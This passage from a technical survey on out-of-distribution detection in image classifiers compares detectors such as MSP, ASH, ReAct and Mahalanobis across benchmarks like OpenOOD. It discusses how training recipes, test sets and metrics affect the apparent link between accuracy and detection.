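ReAct performed much better than the largest logit on the original network but worse on the TorchVision 2 network. SCALE, which also adjusts feature values, likewise performed much worse at high accuracies, although it still had the best average rank over the 56 networks. GRAM's AUROC averaged only 1.74 points lower than on the original network. Krumpl and colleagues suspect that researchers have tuned many detectors to the original recipe, since several of them performed best or nearly best on that network.

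An analysis of variance measured this dependence by dividing the total variation in AUROC among its possible sources. The group of test images (near, far, extreme or synthetic) accounted for 34.22%. The interaction between network and detector accounted for 21.05%, more than the network (9.69%) and the detector (7.08%) combined.

An interaction is a difference that neither factor explains alone. Suppose detector A has an AUROC of 90% on one network and 80% on another, while detector B has 80% on the first and 90% on the second. Both networks and both detectors average 85%, so all of the variation comes from the pairing. When Krumpl and colleagues left out the near-OOD images, on which most detectors do badly, the interaction's share of the variation rose to about a third.

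These shares also limit how much accuracy could explain. Accuracy depends only on the network, so in a pooled comparison it can account for no more than the network's 9.69% share. Its linear correlation with detection therefore can't exceed about 0.31 in either direction, however closely the two are linked once the other factors are averaged out.

An average over 21 detectors can understate how well a network detects unfamiliar data in practice, because a user will choose one detector, preferably one that suits the network. If a training recipe makes ReAct perform badly but leaves GRAM unaffected, the average falls, but a user who switches from ReAct to GRAM may lose little.

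### Why the studies disagree

Vaze and colleagues found an almost perfect correlation between accuracy and detection among ResNets, while Krumpl and colleagues found almost none among ResNet-50s at or above the baseline. The two results are compatible because standard ResNets differ mainly in size, and greater size can improve accuracy and detection together, whereas Krumpl and colleagues' 56 networks were all the same size.

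In Galil and colleagues' survey, the correlation between a network's number of parameters and its AUROC varied widely with network design. At the middle difficulty level, it was between 0.79 and 0.94 within the ResNet, Swin and ViT families, strongly negative in some other families, and 0.45 over all the networks. The result of a comparison that mixes designs therefore depends partly on which designs it includes.

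The studies also differ in whether the networks had prior exposure to the "unfamiliar" classes. Vaze and colleagues note that their vision transformer did not fit the general trend, but it had been pre-trained on classes from the unfamiliar sets. Galil and colleagues found that pre-training on ImageNet-21k improved detection, but their unfamiliar images also came from ImageNet-21k. Krumpl and colleagues used only networks trained on ImageNet's thousand classes. In a small additional test, four vision transformers were more accurate than the ResNets but no better at detection.

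The link between accuracy and detection also depends on the detector. The first two surveys relied mainly on MSP or the largest logit, and the arithmetic above shows that MSP is inherently linked to accuracy. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues used 20 detectors and found that the link varied greatly among them.

A narrow range of accuracy can also weaken a correlation even if the underlying relationship stays the same. Suppose each point of accuracy adds half a point of AUROC, and other influences add variation with a standard deviation of 3 points. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points across the networks, the correlation is 0.86, but if the standard deviation is 2 points, the correlation falls to 0.32. This may explain part of the drop in correlation that Galil and colleagues saw among their most accurate networks, but it can't explain why recipes with nearly equal accuracy differed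 by 9 or 10 points in AUROC.

Wang and colleagues reported a negative correlation in large-scale tests. Krumpl and colleagues attribute this correlation to a narrow set of networks trained with outlier exposure.

Researchers can't change accuracy directly, so these correlations don't show how detection would change if accuracy alone changed. Researchers instead change the labels, augmentation, network size or training length, and each of these can affect the scores in its own way. For example, one of the 56 networks kept its spatial filters at random values throughout training. Its accuracy was 74.87%, close to that of ordinary training, but its average AUROC was only 79.83%.

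Even with the design fixed, the 56 recipes differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Krumpl and colleagues also tested only one trained network for most recipes, so the figures don't show how much the results would vary if training were repeated.

Pairs of networks that differ in only one element of design or training give better evidence about causes. Galil and colleagues compared such pairs. Distillation improved detection more than the other changes they tested at most of the harder levels, while pre-training on ImageNet-21k helped more at the easiest ones. Adversarial training made little difference. These comparisons can show how a change affects detection, but not that it does so by raising accuracy. Lee and Cheon's experiments suggest that distillation may work in another way, since their students had about the same AUROC as their teachers.

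## Tests of the benchmarks and detectors

Detection results depend on the network, the unfamiliar images in the test, the score used to rank images and the measure used to summarise the ranking. Any of the last three can create an apparent trade-off between detection and accuracy or hide a real one. Researchers can measure their effects by changing the test while keeping the networks or training recipes the same.

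### Sixteen pairs of datasets

Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared MSP, ODIN and the Mahalanobis score in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, an early test of this kind. They trained ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and photographs of house numbers, and combined these datasets with seven unfamiliar ones to make 16 pairs. No detector was best on every pair, although earlier papers had presented ODIN and the Mahalanobis score as improvements on previous detectors.

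The Mahalanobis score beat ODIN on 12 of the 16 pairs, but on only 3 when the networks were trained on a tenth of the images. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this decline to the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which takes many images to estimate. With the small training sets, their own distance score, which needs no covariance matrix, beat Mahalanobis on 10 pairs but lost to ODIN on 13. In these counts, a lead of a tenth of a point weighs the same as a lead of ten points.

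They also built two artificial datasets of points on a plane, on which the classifiers made no mistakes. In one, the unfamiliar points lay far from both the familiar points and the boundary between the classes. MSP had an AUROC of 0%, while the distance to the nearest training point had 100%. In the other, the unfamiliar points lay near the boundary, next to a few stray familiar points. MSP had an AUROC of 100% there, while the distance had 32.5%. A classifier with perfect accuracy can therefore detect unfamiliar points perfectly or fail completely, depending on where the points lie and which score is used. Tajwar and colleagues conclude that detecting anything unfamiliar is too broad a task, and that researchers should look for narrower settings in which methods behave consistently.

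### What OpenOOD standardised

Zhang and colleagues, who built OpenOOD v1.5, surveyed more than 100 papers and found no consistent choice of test sets. Their benchmark fixes the familiar and unfamiliar data for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and ImageNet-200. It also imposes several rules:

- Test sets of unfamiliar images must not contain known classes. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 such images from TinyImageNet and 1,305 from a dataset of places.
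- Outliers for training must not share classes with the unfamiliar test images. The first version of OpenOOD broke this rule, which turned detection into ordinary classification of classes the network had already seen.
- Experimenters must tune detectors on separate validation images whose classes do not appear in the test.
- Unfamiliar images must not carry obvious artefacts. The benchmark excludes popular resized copies of two datasets because a detector could recognise the resizing instead of the new classes.

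Some of the test sets for Supervision Adaptation would have failed the rule about known classes.

No single detector was best across the standardised tests. On near-OOD images for CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 90.64%, while ASH, which removes small feature values and rescales the rest, had 75.27%. On ImageNet, ASH did better, with 78.17% compared with 71.10% for the nearest-neighbour score.

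The benchmark also reports ID accuracy beside AUROC. The table shows some of the results for ImageNet-200, in per cent.

| Training | Score | ID accuracy | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | MSP | 86.37 | 83.34 | 90.13 |
| Ordinary | ASH | 86.37 | 82.38 | 93.90 |
| RegMixup | MSP | 87.25 | 84.13 | 90.81 |
| RegMixup | ASH | 87.25 | 79.38 | 92.74 |
| AugMix | MSP | 87.01 | 83.49 | 90.68 |
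| AugMix | ASH | 87.01 | 82.87 | 94.66 |
| Outlier exposure | The method's own | 85.82 | 84.84 | 89.02 |
| GODIN | The method's own | 84.56 | 77.28 | 92.33 |

RegMixup raised accuracy by 0.9 points. It also improved detection with MSP, but with ASH it lowered near-OOD AUROC by 3 points, so whether the same networks improve on both measures or trade one for the other depends on the detection score. AugMix improved accuracy, and it improved detection with both scores.

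The choice of unfamiliar images matters just as much. GODIN was 1.8 points less accurate than ordinary training with MSP. Its AUROC was 2.2 points higher on far-OOD images but 6.1 points lower on near-OOD images, so it seems to trade accuracy for better detection only when the test uses far-OOD images. Outlier exposure improved detection of near-OOD images but worsened it for far-OOD ones. Zhang and colleagues found that training outliers help mainly when the unfamiliar test images resemble them.

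Most of the training methods tested lost less than 1 point of accuracy. UDG, which also trains on outliers, was an exception. On ImageNet-200, its accuracy was 68.11% and its near-OOD AUROC was 74.30%, both far below the scores from ordinary training.

Full-spectrum tests count altered images of known classes as familiar. On ImageNet, this cut MSP's near-OOD AUROC from 76.02% to 60.79%, and most detectors lost more than 10 points. MOS, which first sorts images into broad groups of classes, lost the least, falling from 72.85% to 66.17%. It therefore ranked above MSP in the full-spectrum test, despite ranking below it in the standard one.

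PixMix, which blends photographs with fractals and similar patterns during training, raised accuracy on the mixture of ordinary and altered images from 54.35% to 57.27%. Its effect on detection in the full-spectrum far-OOD test again depended on the detector. AUROC rose from 72.32% to 73.47% with MSP but fell from 83.49% to 70.00% with GradNorm, a score based on the size of the network's gradients.

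### Held-out classes and other datasets

Researchers usually test OOD detection on images from other datasets, and open-set recognition on classes from the same dataset that were left out of training. Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds of test and found that methods that did well in one usually did well in the other.

Mixup is an exception in their results. The table gives the average AUROC (%) of ResNet-18 networks on six other datasets and in four tests with unseen classes, most of which were built from the CIFAR datasets.

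| Score | Other datasets, ordinary | Other datasets, mixup | Unseen classes, ordinary | Unseen classes, mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 93.41 | 87.82 | 88.90 | 89.11 |
| Maximum logit | 94.38 | 86.57 | 90.32 | 90.65 |
| Energy | 94.53 | 83.48 | 90.34 | 90.59 |

Mixup raised in-distribution accuracy by 0.1 to 0.4 points in every test. It lowered AUROC by 6 to 11 points when the unfamiliar data came from other datasets, but raised AUROC slightly when the data came from unseen classes. A researcher using only the open-set tests, which use unseen classes, would therefore conclude that mixup improves both generalisation and detection.

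Wang and colleagues suggest that mixup harms detection by reducing the size of the features, but this doesn't explain why mixup didn't harm the open-set results. The source of the images doesn't fully explain the results either, because Pinto and colleagues found that mixup made it harder for networks trained on CIFAR-10 to detect CIFAR-100 images, although the two datasets come from the same collection.

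### New classes and altered images tested separately

Images from another dataset usually differ from the familiar ones in both class and appearance, so Wang and colleagues also built larger tests that separate the two. For new classes, they used SSB, a benchmark that treats ImageNet's thousand classes as known and other ImageNet-21k classes as unfamiliar. They also used CUB, a collection of images of 200 bird species, with some species known and others unfamiliar. For changes in appearance, they used ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R.

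They trained ResNet-50 networks with and without outlier exposure, taking outliers either from photographs of places or from YFCC15M, a set of 15 million web images. The table shows AUROC in per cent. The outlier-exposure columns use the maximum logit.

| Test set | Ordinary, MSP | Ordinary, maximum logit | Outliers from places | Outliers from YFCC15M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet new classes, easy | 80.16 | 80.28 | 82.42 | 79.37 |
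| ImageNet new classes, hard | 75.01 | 75.05 | 75.58 | 72.55 |
| New bird species, easy | 88.11 | 88.29 | 79.16 | 75.19 |
| New bird species, hard | 79.43 | 79.33 | 73.83 | 70.28 |
| ImageNet-C | 64.63 | 67.92 | 61.77 | 64.12 |
| ImageNet-R | 80.53 | 86.71 | 80.53 | 82.01 |

On the small CIFAR-10 benchmark, outlier exposure had raised MSP's average AUROC from 93.41% to 98.57%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the method struggles on larger benchmarks. Their evidence is clearest for birds, where the method lost 5 to 13 points. But it was slightly better than ordinary training at detecting new ImageNet classes when the outliers came from places.

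Their explanation is that outlier exposure works when the outliers resemble the test images. They measured the average distance in feature space from each unfamiliar image to its nearest outliers, and AUROC fell as this distance grew. The 300,000 random images used as outliers for CIFAR-10 closely resembled its test sets, but a network learns little about an unseen species of bird from photographs of places.

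Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, tested this dependence more directly. They divided ImageNet classes into known classes, negative classes that could be used as outliers in training, and unknown classes that appeared only in the test. Training with the uniform target improved almost all the detectors they applied. But most methods worked well on new pictures of the negative classes and tended to do poorly on the unknown classes, especially in the harder tests. A test therefore overstates how well a system will detect new classes if its unfamiliar classes also served as outliers in training.

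Wang and colleagues recommend scores that depend on the size of the features, such as the maximum logit and energy. In the table, however, the maximum logit beats MSP by an average of only 0.06 points on the four tests with new classes, compared with 3.3 points on ImageNet-C and 6.2 on ImageNet-R. At this scale, it is therefore mainly better at flagging altered images of known classes, which would be an error in a full-spectrum test.

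The reported negative correlation between accuracy and detection appears only on large datasets, while on small ones the two rise together. Each trend is based on only four training methods: ordinary training, ARPL, and outlier exposure with two different sources of outliers. This supports Krumpl and colleagues' view that the negative correlation comes from a narrow set of networks.

### Detectors for convolutional networks and transformers

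Zhang and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 with two vision transformers. The transformers were more accurate on ImageNet (81.14% and 81.59%, against 76.18%) but had no clear advantage in detection. ASH and ReAct, the two best detection scores on the ResNet-50, did much worse on the transformers, while a variant of the Mahalanobis score did better. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the transformers' potential remains hidden because most detectors were designed for convolutional networks.

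Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also examined which detectors suit which networks. They trained a convolutional network, VGG-13, from scratch and fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 regrouped into 20 broad classes, and TinyImageNet. They trained VGG-13 with three versions of the loss and ran each combination of network and loss five times.

They sorted the unfamiliar datasets into near, middle and far groups by their distance from the familiar data in the feature space of CLIP, a large pretrained model. The house-number dataset was in the middle group when the familiar data came from a CIFAR dataset, and in the far group when it came from TinyImageNet. In each setting they ranked 22 scores and counted those statistically indistinguishable from the best as tied for first. The table shows the scores that ranked first most consistently.

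| Unfamiliar images | VGG-13 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Energy, maximum logit | No consistent winner |
| Middle | CTM, fDBD, energy | Kernel PCA reconstruction error |
| Far | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, Residual, ViM |

CTM compares the direction of an image's features with the directions of the class means, and fDBD measures how far the features lie from the boundaries between classes. NNGuide adjusts a logit-based score according to the image's similarity to nearby training images. Reconstruction error, Residual and ViM did better on the transformer. These scores measure the part of an image's features that lies outside the main directions of the training data.

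The usual division into near and far images hid some of these differences. Under that division, eight scores tied on far images for the transformer trained on CIFAR-100. When the images were split into three groups, kernel PCA reconstruction error stood out in the middle group, and Residual and ViM stood out in the far group.

Collapse may explain part of the contrast between the networks. One measure, which is higher when the class means and the last layer's weights are less aligned, ranged from 0.03 to 0.13 for VGG-13 and from 0.85 to 1.27 for the transformers. The transformers therefore had less of the alignment that some scores rely on. But the transformers were pretrained and VGG-13 was not, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the design from that of pretraining.

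The main measure in these experiments was AUGRC, the share of inputs that a system accepts when it should have rejected them, averaged over all thresholds, so lower values are better. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared unfamiliar images only with familiar images that the network classified correctly. This removes the arithmetic link between accuracy and detection, because giving low values to misclassified familiar images doesn't improve a score's result. The score that was best by AUGRC was also best or joint best by FPR95 in 83% of the 48 settings.

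No detector is best on every medical imaging benchmark either. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite one medical benchmark in which no score beat MSP across all sources of failure, and another, OpenMIBOOD, in which feature-based scores did best. Someone choosing a detector for a hospital could therefore make a different choice depending on which benchmark they used.

### Whether detectors answer the right question

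Li and colleagues think that better benchmarks and better-matched scores can't solve the underlying problem. A logit-based score measures how unsure the network is about which known class an image belongs to, while a feature-based score measures how far the image's features are from those of the training images. A user wants to know whether the image came from a different distribution, and both scores can be wrong about that.

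In one experiment on logits, a small convolutional network, LeNet-5, was trained on CIFAR-10 automobiles and trucks and then given pictures of dogs. It confidently labelled many of them as trucks. The pictures were clear, so poor image quality doesn't explain the mistake. The network had learned a rule for telling trucks from automobiles, and that rule classed the dogs firmly as trucks. The confidence scores for dogs had almost the same distribution as those for real trucks, so no confidence threshold could separate the two.

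Larger networks made similar mistakes. Across 14 ImageNet models and three unfamiliar datasets, MSP had an average FPR95 of 66.5%.

Their test on text is less convincing. They used BART, a language model trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It accepted about 95% of sentence pairs from a dataset based on image captions. But the same three labels apply to those pairs, so by the usual convention they are altered familiar inputs, which a detector should accept.

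A network trained with an extra class for everything unfamiliar can still miss unfamiliar objects that resemble a familiar class. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters or mice, which are closer to porcupines. This was a severe test, because outlier exposure normally uses hundreds of example classes rather than two, but the result agrees with larger experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Bisgin and colleagues.

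Another remedy is to model the familiar data and flag inputs that have a low density under the model. This fails for a different reason, which is that a more accurate model can be worse at detecting unfamiliar data. Suppose familiar inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data gives higher scores to inputs closer to 0, and its AUROC is 85.5%. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, gives higher scores to smaller numbers, and its AUROC is 92.1%. If the unfamiliar inputs had a mean of −2 instead, the wrong model's AUROC would be 7.9%.

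Li and colleagues found the same conflict in the features of a ResNet-50. The Mahalanobis score amounts to a model of how each class's features vary. As Li and colleagues gradually replaced the measured covariance with one that does not depend on the data, the model fitted familiar images less well, but detection of new classes steadily improved.

The best ranking depends on the ratio $P_O(x)/P_I(x)$, and familiar data contains no information about $P_O$. Li and colleagues are therefore right that a detector built from familiar data alone can't be reliable in general. Tests on suitable images can still show whether such a detector is good enough for a particular use.

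Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier draw a more hopeful conclusion from similar failures. The Mahalanobis score once seemed unsuitable for ImageNet, but later work largely solved the problem by rescaling the features. In their own tests, the rescaled version was the best of all the scores in 34% of the ImageNet comparisons, and the original in 6%. They infer that the score's principle was sound but the features were in the wrong form. However, rescaling does not help when a network gives dogs and trucks the same features.

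### Large pretrained models

Li and colleagues favour pretraining on varied data over other remedies because it gives a network more features for recognising differences. Zhang and colleagues tested two pretrained models on ImageNet, DINOv2 and CLIP. DINOv2 learns from unlabelled images, and they trained a linear classifier on its features. CLIP learns from images paired with text and can classify an image without further training by comparing its features with those of each class name (zero-shot classification).

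The classifier built on DINOv2 beat an ordinary transformer of the same size in ID accuracy and in every detection test. Zero-shot CLIP was much better at far-OOD detection, but its near-OOD results were mixed. Richer features can therefore improve both accuracy and detection, although the gain in detection has limits. Li and colleagues found that, with MSP scoring, the largest DINOv2 model still accepted 56.2% of unfamiliar images in their hardest ImageNet test, compared with 77.4% for a ResNet-50.

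Pretraining also weakens the test. Li and colleagues compared the accuracy and MSP's AUROC of 54 ImageNet models. AUROC rose almost linearly with accuracy up to an accuracy of about 75%, then varied more among the better models. Models that had already seen the unfamiliar classes during pretraining on ImageNet-21k had much higher AUROC but almost the same accuracy.

Such exposure is hard to rule out for models trained on images and text from the web. *OODBench* (2026) argues that the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar data is ill-defined for these models. Outsiders usually can't inspect the training data, because companies release only the finished model or nothing at all.

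In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) respond by defining the boundary separately for each model. They paired images with short phrases for 560 concepts, including recent inventions, fictional objects and items specific to one culture. They count a model as recognising a concept if the similarity between the image's features and the phrase's features exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, they found the highest similarity between each of 2,000 ordinary images and any of the phrases, then chose a value that about 95% of these similarities did not exceed.

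The test covered 37 models that compare images with text as CLIP does. Recognition ranged from 1.3% to 79.8% on the full set of 30,752 images. On a harder subset, the average was 22.8% for models released in 2021 and 52.4% for those released in 2025. But between 2024 and 2025, recognition got worse in five of the seven categories of concept.

This kind of recognition is stricter than classification. Suppose the threshold is 0.30 and a picture of a new device has a similarity of 0.28 to the device's name and at most 0.20 to every other phrase. The model would pick the right name from the list, but Luo and colleagues would count the concept as unrecognised. Their benchmark does not test whether a model can flag images it fails to recognise, so its results are not detection rates.

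*Beyond Raw Similarity* (2026) argues that in models pretrained on images and text, a strong match between an image and a class name is enough for classification but not for reliable detection of unfamiliar data, because similarity becomes badly calibrated when the data shifts. Classification only has to rank the class names correctly for one image, whereas detection compares similarities across images.

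### Scoring both abilities together

Most benchmarks report accuracy and AUROC in separate columns, and neither number shows how often the whole system gives a useful answer.

Bisgin and colleagues use the open-set classification rate curve. At each threshold, it plots the share of known images that the system both accepts and classifies correctly against the share of unknown images that it accepts. A correct prediction on a rejected image does not count, so an improvement in either classification or detection can't hide a loss in the other.

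Wang and colleagues propose outlier-aware accuracy for tests that mix ordinary and altered images. The measure counts a success when the system accepts an image and classifies it correctly, or when it flags an altered image that it would have misclassified. For example, a network that correctly classifies 90 of 100 ordinary images and 60 of 100 altered ones has an outlier-aware accuracy of 75% without a detector. A detector might accept 88 of the correctly classified ordinary images and 50 of the correctly classified altered ones, and flag 20 of the 40 misclassified altered images. The system would then succeed on 158 of the 200 images, which raises its outlier-aware accuracy to 79%.

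Averaged over thresholds, the ordinary network scored 0.661 with MSP, 0.658 with the maximum logit and 0.655 with energy. The maximum logit and energy had been clearly better than MSP at detecting altered images when measured by AUROC. The order changes because this measure, unlike AUROC, does not count flagging an altered image as a success if the network would have classified it correctly. Outlier exposure with YFCC15M scored between 0.583 and 0.623, lower than ordinary training with each of the five detection scores tested.

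The scores differ only slightly, and the average includes thresholds that nobody would use, such as one that rejects nearly everything. A user with a particular application would learn more from the value at the intended threshold, measured on a realistic mixture of ordinary and altered images.
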